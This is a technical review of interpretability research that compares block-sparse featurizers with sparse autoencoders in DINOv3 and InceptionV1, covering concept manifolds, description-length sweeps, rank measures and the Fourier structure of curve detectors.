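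Fel and colleagues generated the data under the same assumption they used to derive block sparsity, and no subspace in the data had more than three dimensions. The scores therefore show only that block-sparse featurizers recover manifolds when that assumption holds.

The SAE's score of 0.53 shows that the SAE has not captured the factors in small groups of atoms, but it doesn't show how much of their geometry is missing from the code. If an SAE tiles a circle with 24 atoms, the score uses only two of them, even if all 24 together contain the circle perfectly.

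Jerpelea and Amith Ananthram of Columbia University provide an outside check. They built a similar benchmark with 64 segments and 64 curved manifolds. On it, they compared a Grassmannian featurizer, with 256 three-dimensional blocks and four active at a time, to an SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried two methods of grouping the SAE's atoms after training, one based on partial correlation, which removes indirect links much as Ising couplings do. The data came in two versions, one where factors occurred independently and one where some tended to occur together.

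| Method | Mean R², independent factors | Mean R², correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the SAE's atoms nearly doubled its score on independent factors. Much of the geometry that seemed missing was therefore present but scattered across atoms. Grouping was less reliable when factors were correlated, because atoms from different manifolds then seem to belong together. Correlation did not affect the block-sparse featurizer.

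Its score of 0.77 is still well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report. Fel and colleagues chose the best from a range of configurations for each method, while Jerpelea used one configuration for this comparison and left out the learned scale γ. Nobody has established which difference explains the gap.

### Block-sparse featurizers also split manifolds

Part of the shortfall comes from blocks that share a manifold. Jerpelea trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting point, and counted how many blocks each factor needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Each factor needed one block, two blocks or more than eight, and Jerpelea counted more than eight as a failure. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always needed one block, while the number for other shapes varied from run to run. Every factor fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none is impossible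 to recover.

Splitting persisted with dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 blocks would have been exactly one per factor. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made it worse, and every factor was split. The same pattern appeared when factors occurred independently, so correlations between them are not the cause.

Jerpelea describes this as tiling, but the pieces differ from those of an SAE. The two blocks tend to hold nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold, whereas SAE atoms cover different stretches of it. For a circle, one block might hold cos θ and the other sin θ, so each would reconstruct half of the variance and neither alone would determine the angle.

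Jerpelea followed 83 such pairs through training to find out how they form. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same factor around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first grew more similar, reaching about twice the overlap of random pairs, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

In Jerpelea's explanation, both blocks first learn the factor's strongest axes of variation, which makes them similar. Each block then learns only from the activations on which it is active, so training reinforces the differences between them. Once they have separated, each covers variation that the other misses, and removing either would raise the loss.

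Jerpelea presents this as a guess and notes a difficulty. Two blocks that capture perpendicular parts of a manifold reconstruct it best when both are active. But with four factors and four active blocks, using two blocks for one factor leaves another factor with none. The pairs were active together more often than chance predicts, but not very often, and it is unclear why training produces this arrangement. Removing the extra loss term that trains unselected blocks made no significant difference.

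The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the featurizer selects its active blocks:

1. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and accepts them one at a time.
2. If a block overlaps with an accepted block by more than 0.1, it skips the new block and credits the accepted one with a win. The overlap here counts only the directions that the blocks actually use.
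3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other in all later contests between them.
4. It stops when it has accepted k blocks.

The contests begin after about 16 passes through the data, so that blocks have time to specialise. Two thresholds are necessary because many pairs overlap early in training but later settle on different factors, and only about a third of the pairs that cross 0.1 are really splitting one factor. Once a pair's overlap passes 0.1, its two blocks can no longer both be active on the same activation. If they share a factor, each has to learn to reconstruct all of it, so they become more alike until their overlap passes 0.5 and one of them drops out. Otherwise, they drift apart and stop competing.

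On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Those data consist of artificial factors in random subspaces, which overlap little. In a real model, related concepts may have overlapping subspaces, as the outline atoms in DINOv2 suggest. The rule could then suppress one of two concepts that are both present.

Giving every block three dimensions caused the opposite problem, since one block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated segments. Jerpelea therefore tried a mixture of blocks with one, two and three dimensions. A correct assignment of factors to blocks would have given a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training did not find it under any of four selection rules. Selecting by norm favoured the three-dimensional blocks, and correcting for size favoured the one-dimensional ones. Once a factor was assigned to a block of the wrong size,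 moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

Jerpelea also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP. Using rendered images, they found blocks dedicated to colour, position, orientation and shape. But when they tested the effect of removing blocks on labelled photographs, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. They don't quantify this splitting or report results for Tournament Top-K on either model.

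## How many dimensions a concept in DINOv3 uses

Jerpelea could tell that blocks had split or merged factors because the factors were known in advance. For DINOv3, nobody has a list of the true concepts and their dimensions. A researcher who trains a block-sparse featurizer on it has to choose the block dimension b first, and that choice affects how many dimensions the model's concepts appear to have.

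Fel and colleagues looked for the block size b that describes the activations most compactly, then measured how much of each block the codes fill. They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average. Their results favour small blocks over single directions in most settings, but this average depends heavily on how one counts dimensions.

### Counting bits instead of errors

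Reconstruction error can't show how many dimensions a concept uses, because every added parameter lowers it. A single block with b = 768 would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. In Fel and colleagues' tests, R² rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the dimension of each block. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, saw the same trend when they used labelled objects to guide the training of block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3. Widening the blocks from 8 to 12 dimensions raised the explained variance by 1.6 percentage points but required 50 percent more parameters and active numbers.

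To decide whether such a gain is worth its cost, Fel and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, which Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey had applied to SAEs in 2024. The principle treats a featurizer as a compression scheme and prefers the one that can transmit an activation, to a fixed accuracy, in the fewest bits. The total has four parts:

- the labels of the active blocks, which take log₂ of the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G
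- the coordinates inside those blocks
- the residual, meaning whatever the blocks fail to reconstruct
- the dictionary itself, whose cost is shared among all the activations it describes.

There are about 2⁸¹ ways to choose 8 blocks out of 4,096, so labeling the active blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions, the dictionary contains 12,288 directions, of which 24 are active at a time. An SAE that treated those directions as separate atoms would need about 247 bits to identify the active ones. The block code needs about 166 fewer bits because each label selects three directions at once.

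Encoding a coordinate with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the squared error that the scheme tolerates. If the variance is 15 times the tolerated error, this is 2 bits. Summing the same formula over the 768 axes of the residual gives the number of bits needed to encode the residual. The dictionary adds little when many activations share it. With 4,096 three-dimensional blocks and 300 million activations, it adds less than half a bit per activation.

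Raising b while keeping G and k fixed therefore doesn't change the number of bits needed for the labels. It adds bits for the coordinates and removes bits from the residual, and the best b is the one that gives the smallest total.

The result depends on the coding scheme as well as the featurizer. The label formula treats all combinations of blocks or atoms as equally likely. If three SAE atoms nearly always fire together, another scheme could give that combination a shorter label, so 247 bits is an upper limit. The mixture of factor analyzers has long descriptions because it gives some weight to every region, but Fel and colleagues found that keeping only the top region shortened them considerably with little effect on R².

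### How much detail a task needs

Fel and colleagues based the tolerated error δ on how much distortion DINOv3's activations can take before they become less useful. They trained linear probes on intact activations for three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, segmenting scenes and estimating depth. They then froze the probes and fed them activations rounded more and more coarsely.

Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy, measured as the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within 25 percent of the true value. The main results use the lower of these two fidelity floors, 0.8, which allows an error of 20 percent of the variance.

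Rounding is a mild kind of damage, though, because it scatters small errors over all 768 numbers, whereas a featurizer tends to lose whole concepts that were too weak to make the top k. An R² of 0.8 could therefore be harmless for rounding but harmful for a featurizer. Running the frozen probes on the featurizer's own reconstructions would check this directly.

The floor is also hard for a sparse code to reach. Chang and Krutsylo trained a Vanilla featurizer with 4,096 blocks of 12 dimensions and 32 active blocks, which explained about 80 percent of the variance. That code describes a 768-dimensional activation with 384 numbers. The comparison is rough because their setup differed from the sweep's, with only 2,000 training images. But it suggests that the much shorter codes interpretability researchers favour leave a lot of the variance unexplained.

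The way the scheme counts bits for the residual therefore matters. The standard formula assigns no bits to an axis where the leftover variance is at or below δ. Fel and colleagues use the smoothed version given above so that the best b changes less abruptly as δ varies. If a featurizer leaves exactly 20 percent of the variance, spread evenly over all 768 axes, the standard formula assigns no bits to this residual, while the smoothed one assigns half a bit per axis, or 384 bits in total. With the smoothed formula, better reconstruction therefore continues to lower the bit count after the featurizer has reached the floor, which favours larger blocks.

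### The sweep over 288 featurizers

Fel and colleagues trained all three variants on patch activations from the final layer of DINOv3's ViT-B. They tried nine block dimensions from 1 to 32, dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. They excluded any combination with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active numbers, leaving 96 configurations per variant, or 288 in all.

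For the Grassmannian featurizer, blocks with more than one dimension gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity. Blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary widened. The Group Lasso version tolerated the largest blocks but left a larger residual.

The Vanilla version supports the claim least. Its best block dimension was between 1 and 3, so in some settings single directions were at least as good as blocks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that all three variants describe activations more compactly than direction-based featurizers. Fel and colleagues attribute the lower best dimension to the Vanilla version's separate encoder and decoder, which already let it spread a concept's structure across atoms.

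They also say that the minima are shallow and the grid coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect but not any particular value of b. Other researchers chose different values. Jerpelea tried many configurations on DINOv3 and CLIP and considered b = 3 the best, while Chang and Krutsylo used 12 in their main experiments.

The advantage of blocks over single directions in reconstruction was largest in narrow dictionaries and shrank as the dictionaries widened. Fel and colleagues explain that a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks. If so, part of the advantage in narrow dictionaries may come simply from having more directions.

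### More directions or better-organised ones

The main comparison fixes the number of blocks (G) and the number active at once (k) while increasing the number of directions per block (b). With G = 4,096 and k = 8, the single-direction baseline has 4,096 directions and describes each activation with 8 numbers. The version with b = 4 has 16,384 directions and uses 32 numbers, so its better reconstruction is unsurprising. The scheme's penalty for the larger dictionary is almost zero if it is spread over enough activations.

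At equal G and k, both codes select 8 of 4,096 units and use 81 bits for labels, so the 166-bit saving on labels doesn't affect this comparison. Fel and colleagues call the label term the most important one because it separates block sparsity from ordinary sparsity, but here the shorter description at b = 4 comes entirely from a lower residual. The comparison shows that a few extra coordinates per active unit save more bits than they use, but not that grouping directions into blocks is better than letting the same number of directions activate independently.

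An equal-atom comparison would test this by giving both codes the same numbers of directions and active coordinates. Their label lengths would then differ widely.

| Block code, 8 of 4,096 active | Bits for labels | SAE with equal atoms and active numbers | Bits for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 81 | 16 of 8,192 | 164 |
| b = 3 | 81 | 24 of 12,288 | 247 |
| b = 4 | 81 | 32 of 16,384 | 330 |
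| b = 8 | 81 | 64 of 32,768 | 664 |

The SAE, however, can activate any combination of atoms, including every combination that the block code allows, so its best possible reconstruction is at least as good. To make up for the SAE's longer labels at b = 4, the lower residual would have to save about 250 bits. If the coordinates take about the same number of bits in both codes, this requires cutting the residual variance by more than a third along every axis. Blocks might well do better in such a comparison, especially with the simple label formula.

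The sweep contains the featurizers for three of the four rows and lacks only the SAE with 12,288 atoms. But Fel and colleagues do not compare the two featurizers in each matching pair. The closest test is Jerpelea's comparison of an SAE and a block-sparse featurizer with equal numbers of parameters, which used synthetic data and measured recovery rather than description length.

The Grassmannian baseline may be further handicapped because, at b = 1, it presumably still uses the same directions to encode and decode. Most SAEs don't have this restriction, and neither does the Vanilla baseline, the variant where single directions did best.

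### Three measures of a block's dimension

A block with b = 16 might use anywhere from one to all 16 dimensions. To find out how many, Fel and colleagues collected each block's codes from the activations where it was active and computed the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the perpendicular axes where the codes vary most. This list of variances is called a spectrum, and three measures convert it into a number of dimensions.

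- The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest single variance.
- The participation ratio is the square of the total, divided by the sum of the squared variances.
- The effective rank turns the variances into shares pⱼ of the total and computes exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), the exponential of their entropy.

Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 total 8, so the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. The shares of variance are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and their entropy is 1.75 · ln 2, so the effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. All three measures equal 1 if one axis has all the variance, and b if all b axes have equal variance. Otherwise, the stable rank is never the largest of the three and the effective rank is never the smallest.

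The mean stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off near 3, even for blocks with b = 16. The claim that concepts are three-dimensional on average comes from this result. In the same sweep, utilization (effective rank divided by b) was about 0.6 to 0.66 at b = 16 for the Vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, which means an effective rank of about 10.

Both numbers can be right, because a block may have one strong axis and many weak ones.

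| Variances in a 16-dimensional block | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Share of variance on the top three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 1, thirteen of 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| One of 7.5, fifteen of 1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 42% |

The average block in the sweep must resemble the second row more than the first. It is three-dimensional in the sense that its total variance is three times the variance of its strongest axis, but three coordinates may miss much of what the block contains. The number of axes needed to capture, say, 90 percent of a block's variance would more directly show how many dimensions it uses.

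The weak axes should count if they capture variation within the block's own concept, however subtle. They could instead come from interference by other active concepts with overlapping subspaces, in which case discounting them, as the stable rank does, would be correct. Both would produce the same long tail of small variances, so a researcher can't distinguish them from the spectrum alone and would have to vary a weak axis and look at what changes in the images or in the model's behaviour.

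Fel and colleagues' definition of stable rank is slightly unclear. They apply it to a block's codes in one passage and to the covariance of those codes in another. Using the covariance squares every variance, which would lower the result for the first spectrum from 2 to about 1.4.

The results for b = 16 also come from a narrow part of the sweep, because size limits restricted such blocks to dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 blocks, with 8 or 16 active. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues describe the range of two to four dimensions as an average over 32,000 concepts. The sweep's dictionaries of that width had blocks of at most four dimensions, which can't have a stable rank above 4. If the average comes from those dictionaries, the block size sets its upper limit. The post doesn't present the result as "a final answer".

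Group Lasso blocks differed, with a utilization of about 0.17 at b = 16, which gives an effective rank of 2.7. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the way the method shrinks codes towards zero. However, Chang and Krutsylo report that the released Group Lasso implementation leaves a block's code unchanged, rather than shrinking it, whenever its norm exceeds the threshold. If the sweep used that implementation, the low utilization needs another explanation.

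### From the rank of a block to the shape of a concept

These figures all describe blocks, and a block may not correspond to one concept. A block that merges three unrelated one-dimensional concepts, as sometimes happened in Jerpelea's synthetic tests, can have a stable rank of 3 even though each concept has only one dimension. Splitting a concept across blocks has the opposite effect. If two blocks each hold one axis of a circle, both have rank 1, although the circle spans two dimensions. Nobody has measured how often either happens in DINOv3, so we don't know whether the errors cancel out.

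Using a single b for the whole dictionary also requires a compromise between simple and complex concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) adds a penalty that encourages the removal of unnecessary dimensions from each block, although the work concerns language models.

Even a perfect count of dimensions would not show that a concept is curved, because all three measures depend only on the relative sizes of the variances. If orientation is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the variance along each of the plane's two axes is 0.5. If points fill the disc inside that circle evenly, each variance is 0.25. All three measures give exactly 2 in both cases, and would also give 2 for a two-dimensional bell-shaped cloud with equal variances.

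A curve can also look one-dimensional. A single direction nearly captures the quarter circle of orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which has a stable rank of only 1.04. The sweep can therefore support the claim that many blocks vary along several axes, but not that they contain curved manifolds.

Fel and colleagues suggest that concepts might have about three dimensions because the tasks that DINOv3 supports are spatial, and images are projections of a three-dimensional world. Finding a different number in models trained on other kinds of data would support this explanation, but they report no such comparison.

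### Which of the dimensions a task reads

A block may vary along three axes while the rest of the model, or a classifier trained on it, uses only one. Linear probes give some evidence about what information can be read from the codes. Fel and colleagues froze DINOv3 and the featurizers, trained probes on the block codes for the same three tasks as before, and compared them with probes on raw activations. The codes did better than raw activations on classification, and came close to but did not surpass them on segmentation and depth. Performance on all three tasks rose with the number of active blocks.

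The gain in classification could have causes other than better geometry. A code from the sweep has thousands of numbers, while an activation has 768, so the code's probe has many more weights to fit. The researchers also summarised each image by the largest absolute value that each number reached on any patch. This suits a sparse code, which indicates whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, better than it suits raw activations. The shortfall on the other two tasks shows that the codes lose some detail or make it harder to read. Both tasks require an answer for each location, and depth was also the task that tolerated rounding least.

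*Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much a task's output depends on each direction in a vision transformer's activations. It starts with a decoder, which turns the activations into an output such as a depth map. The entries of the decoder's Jacobian matrix J give how much each number in the output changes when each number in the activations changes slightly. Moving the activations by a tiny step v changes the output by about Jv, so ‖Jv‖² measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. The matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, contains this information for every direction.

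They then measured the share of a task's total sensitivity in its 20 most important directions, averaged over 50 images. The share was about 96 percent for Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation model, and 33 percent for the class token of DINOv2. The effective rank of the sensitivity, calculated with the same entropy formula as above, was between 20 and 34 for depth and 270 for the class token.

These figures are not dimensions of concepts, because each direction covers the activations of a whole image, which are 197,376 numbers (257 vectors of length 768). A single direction for depth spreads almost evenly over all the patches. Bond and colleagues did not study DINOv3, and they assume nothing about whether features lie on manifolds.

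Their results are still relevant to the fidelity floors. Random error spread evenly over 197,376 dimensions puts only about 0.01 percent of its energy into any given 20 of them. A depth decoder could therefore tolerate a lot of diffuse rounding error and still fail if a featurizer dropped the few directions it relies on. The same concern applies to the probes in the rounding test, although they were simpler than this decoder.

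The method could also be applied to individual blocks by computing ‖Jv‖² for a step v along each of a block's axes. If only one axis affected any output, the concept would occupy several dimensions in the activations, but the model would use only one of them. Bond and colleagues did not try this, and the ranks from the sweep measure only how the codes vary.

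## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Curves in InceptionV1 are an easier case than blocks in DINOv3. Researchers can draw a curve at any angle, and they have known since 2020 that the network has neurons that respond to a curve's angle. In DINOv3, rank measurements can't show whether a block holds one curved concept, partly because nobody knows in advance which quantity the block should track.

### Ten neurons, each with a preferred orientation

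In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in stage 3b. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Its response is a roughly bell-shaped function of orientation, and the next neuron begins to respond where this response fades.

The researchers wanted to make sure that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that often appears with them. Many of the photographs that most activate neuron 379, for example, show clocks. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. Curves at the preferred orientation produced the strongest responses. Curves about 45 degrees away often brought the neuron close to the point where it stops firing, and curves further away inhibited it. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the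 neuron's total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

The researchers also drew artificial curves so they could change one property at a time. Some of these drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph did. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. But tiny changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth bell curve only approximates their response.

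The ten neurons do not cover the circle of orientations evenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### SAE features in the gaps

Superposition could explain the gaps, since a network can represent an orientation through a combination of neurons even if no single neuron is tuned to it. Gorton (2024) tested this in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* by training an SAE on the 5-by-5 filter branch of stage 3b, where curve neurons are concentrated. The SAE had eight times as many atoms as the branch has neurons.

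On the same kind of artificial curves, some SAE features closely matched the known neurons and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. One double curve neuron split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two orientations and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while that of each single curve feature rose.

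This suggests that the neuron mixes two separate curve features, but also that the features found depend on a training setting. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples. In a later SAE trained on the whole stage, even the most specialised features had only about 80 percent of their positive weight on the 5-by-5 branch, so the first SAE's account was incomplete.

### One block for every orientation

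Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1 and found one block that activates for artificial curves at every orientation. They regard the neurons and the SAE features as partial views of the continuous region inside this block.

Fel and colleagues call the curve manifold "previously undiscovered", which is hard to confirm. Gorton's 2024 paper describes curve features one at a time and does not mention a manifold. However, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had already treated the ten curve neurons as rotated copies of one feature. They described the neurons' joint response as a ten-dimensional vector whose entries change places when the image rotates, which is close to describing a circle sampled at ten points. They also noted that the mathematics of such symmetries has its own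 version of the Fourier transform. Fel and colleagues have a stronger claim to novelty in measuring how the curve varies inside the block, which they say nobody had documented before.

### Splitting the response into harmonics

The researchers started with drawings of a curve at many orientations θ. For each drawing, they recorded the block's contribution m(θ), a vector in the block's subspace. The drawing is the same after a full turn, so m(θ) traces a closed path.

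A Fourier analysis writes any such path as a fixed centre plus a sum of simpler loops, called harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), with ω = 1, 2, 3, …

The fixed vectors a_ω and b_ω span the plane of harmonic ω. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the angle ωθ makes ω full turns, so the path goes round the first plane once, the second twice and the third three times. The harmonics are uncorrelated over a full turn of θ, so the total variance is the sum of their variances, each of which is (‖a_ω‖² + ‖b_ω‖²)/2.

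In the curve block, the first harmonic accounts for 59 percent of the variance, the second for 18 percent and the third for 12 percent. If the path were a plain circle, the first harmonic would account for all of it.

The second harmonic takes the same value for any two curves that are 180 degrees apart, because adding 180 degrees to θ adds 360 degrees to 2θ, which changes neither its cosine nor its sine. Two such curves are like a pair of brackets, ( and ), which run in the same direction but bulge to opposite sides. The second harmonic depends on the direction of the line but not on the side of the bulge, so a neuron whose response depended only on this harmonic would respond equally to both brackets.

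Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees of rotation. They credit the observation to Olah and colleagues and describe it as being about curve neurons. But Olah and colleagues attribute the repetition to symmetry, and their examples appear to be edge and line detectors. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so its detector's response has to repeat whether or not the network has a curve manifold.

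The curve neurons in the two layers before 3b may be a better example. Cammarata and colleagues found that these neurons also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, and called this response an echo. The curve neurons in 3b have no echoes. Adding equal amounts of the first two harmonics produces an echo. If θ is the angle from the preferred orientation, cos θ + cos 2θ is 2 at 0 degrees, falls to about −1.1 near 105 degrees, and rises back to 0 at 180 degrees.

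### What the null test rules out

Fourier analysis can break any closed path into harmonics, even one distorted by random noise, so finding higher harmonics isn't enough to show that the network has a regular structure. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null test to check whether the same result would appear without that structure. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input activations, then made a second version by replacing everything they had removed with random noise of equal variance, independent from one angle to the next. They passed both versions through the same block.

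| Share of variance, in percent | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: first harmonic only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Null: first harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first null shows that the block does not create the harmonics. A featurizer can distort a response by switching a block on and off, but this block stays on at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input. The raw response also has the higher harmonics, in larger proportions.

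The second null rules out random noise, but this is a weak test, because almost any smooth response that isn't a pure cosine would pass it by a wide margin. With 1,800 angles there are about 900 harmonics. Noise would spread the 34.4 percent of the variance that isn't in the first harmonic evenly over the rest, or about 0.04 percent each. The block's second harmonic is about 470 times that.

If, for example, every curve neuron's response were a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, it would fall to 8 percent of its peak at 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, in line with the tests on neuron 379. The first four harmonics of this curve have 43, 30, 16 and 7 percent of its variance. These shares are the same for any group of such neurons, regardless of their number or preferred orientations. The raw network response has similar shares of 44, 26, 17 and 7 percent. A set of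 ordinary tuning curves could therefore produce harmonics of about the observed size, though some of the match may be luck, since the raw response probably includes neurons that aren't curve detectors.

The harmonics are therefore real, but they may only be another way to describe how narrowly the neurons are tuned. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues call them symmetries the model has learned. This is plausible for the second harmonic, because opposite curves share a line direction. It is much less plausible for the third, which repeats every 120 degrees, because a curve turned that far has no obvious resemblance to the original, and a bell-shaped tuning curve has a third harmonic even without such a symmetry.

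Some of the harmonics could also come from the network's ReLU. If a neuron's input is a pure cosine, the ReLU's output has about 84 percent of its variance in the first harmonic and 15 percent in the second. A stricter null test would simulate neurons with the measured tuning widths and check whether the block has more variance in any harmonic than the simulated neurons do.

The table also shows that the block contains only part of the response. A Grassmannian block returns a scaled projection of the activation onto its subspace, so the first two rows would be identical if the entire raw response lay in that subspace. The first harmonic is 43.6 percent of the raw variance and 58.9 percent of the block's, so the block can contain at most 43.6/58.9, or 74 percent, of the raw response's variance across orientations. The rest may belong to curve orientation itself or to other concepts, since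 a drawn curve also excites line and edge detectors.

### One angle, many dimensions

One angle is enough to place a curve on the path, but the first three harmonics together span six dimensions. If the planes are perpendicular and the loops in them are roughly circular, a block can capture the following share of the variance in the curve block:

| Block dimension b | Share of variance |
|---|---|
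| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 8 | 96% |

A two-dimensional block, which seems the natural choice for a circle, would miss about 41 percent. It would still be enough to identify the orientation, since the first harmonic alone gives every angle its own point, but it would not reconstruct the activations well. Training with small blocks could also put the first harmonic in one block and the second in another. A researcher who looked only at the second block would find the same values for a curve and one facing the opposite way.

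The higher harmonics make similar orientations easier to distinguish. On a plain circle with a total variance of 1, the squared distance between two curves 30 degrees apart is 0.27. With the block's first four harmonics, it is 0.80. Curves 180 degrees apart are closer together than on the circle but still far apart. The extra dimensions also allow narrower read-outs. A linear reading of the first harmonic is a cosine, which falls to half its peak 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. Adding equal amounts of the second and third harmonics reduces that angle to about 29 degrees.

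The curve block makes the dimension counts for DINOv3 harder to interpret, because its single angle is enough to produce a similar value. Under the same assumptions, the block's largest single variance is half of 58.9 percent, which gives a stable rank of 3.4, close to the average of about 3 that Fel and colleagues measured in DINOv3.

### Whether tiling belongs to the network

Fel and colleagues say that the large number of SAE curve features is "an artifact of the featurizer" and not a property of the network. This is convincing for the SAE features, because Gorton's experiment with the double curve neuron showed that these features change with the sparsity penalty, and because a block can represent all orientations without dividing them up.

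Fel and colleagues attribute SAE tiling to a sparsity rule that doesn't match the data, and in an appendix they extend this explanation to the curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues found. But no featurizer produced those neurons. InceptionV1 learned them while learning to classify photographs, so their tiling needs a different explanation. Fel and colleagues cite a possible one elsewhere in the paper, a 2018 result by Sengupta and colleagues that units which each respond to a small part of a manifold are optimal for networks whose objective is to preserve the similarities between their inputs. InceptionV1 had a different training objective, so this result is only suggestive.

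The network also uses these neurons individually. Olah and colleagues examined the weights between early and late curve neurons at four orientations 90 degrees apart, which they chose because the weights were especially clean. Each late neuron is excited by the early neuron with the same orientation and inhibited by the one with the opposite orientation. In the layer after 3b, some neurons combine curve neurons into detectors for large circles, and others into detectors for "evolutes", arrangements of curves that face away from the centre. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists spirals and S-shapes among the shapes that 3b builds from curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to copy InceptionV1's algorithm for detecting curves. The resulting curve neurons responded much like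 those in InceptionV1 across a range of orientations and radii.

Defenders of the manifold description can reply that weights only compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum of neurons can equally be described as a linear readout from the block. Harmonics can even make the step simpler to describe. If the weight between two curve neurons depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations, and the neurons cover the circle densely and evenly, each harmonic is multiplied by its own constant and does not mix with the others. When the weight is the cosine of that angle, so that neurons excite those with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one, only the first harmonic is passed on.

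The reply fails at the next step, where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the axes inside the block before the ReLU would change the result, so the neurons' directions matter to the computation in a way that the axes of a trained block and the exact positions of SAE atoms do not.

The number of neurons matters less. Olah and colleagues trained a network similar to InceptionV1, forcing half its neurons into sets of 16 rotated copies, and it learned analogous curve detectors. Its overall accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but the result suggests that a network can cover the same range of orientations with different numbers of neurons.

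The manifold thus describes well what this stage represents, and the neurons are part of how the network computes it. Neither description shows which parts of the block later layers depend on. Researchers could test this by removing one harmonic at a time from the activations and measuring the effect on the circle and line detectors in the next layer. If removing the second and third harmonics had little effect, most of the block's extra dimensions would be irrelevant to those detectors.

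## Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

Researchers could study curves in InceptionV1 closely because they could draw a curve at any angle. A 3D renderer gives them similar control over light, since they can place the sun and calculate how much of its light reaches an object. Fel and colleagues used a renderer to search DINOv3 for blocks that follow the lighting of a scene, whatever object is in it. They found two and present them as a concept manifold for lighting and shadow. Their measurements show that one block follows a physical quantity but don't show that it contains a manifold.

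### The rendering experiment

Fel and colleagues began by measuring how smoothly concepts vary across an image. For each image, they mapped the strength of each of the eight strongest concepts over a 14-by-14 grid of patches and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 active units, the maps were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. Because light tends to change gradually across a surface, they suspected that some blocks track physical properties of the scene. But a smooth map only hints at this, because a block that covers a whole object would also produce one.

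They then rendered twelve 3D models in Blender, a graphics program, while varying the sun's azimuth (its compass direction) and elevation (its angle above the horizon, from 15 to 90 degrees). At 90 degrees the sun is overhead, so azimuth makes no difference. They applied a Grassmannian featurizer, with three-dimensional blocks by default, to patch activations from the final layer of DINOv3's ViT-B. They ranked its blocks by how their contributions varied with azimuth and elevation across all twelve models, so a block that responded to only one shape would rank low.

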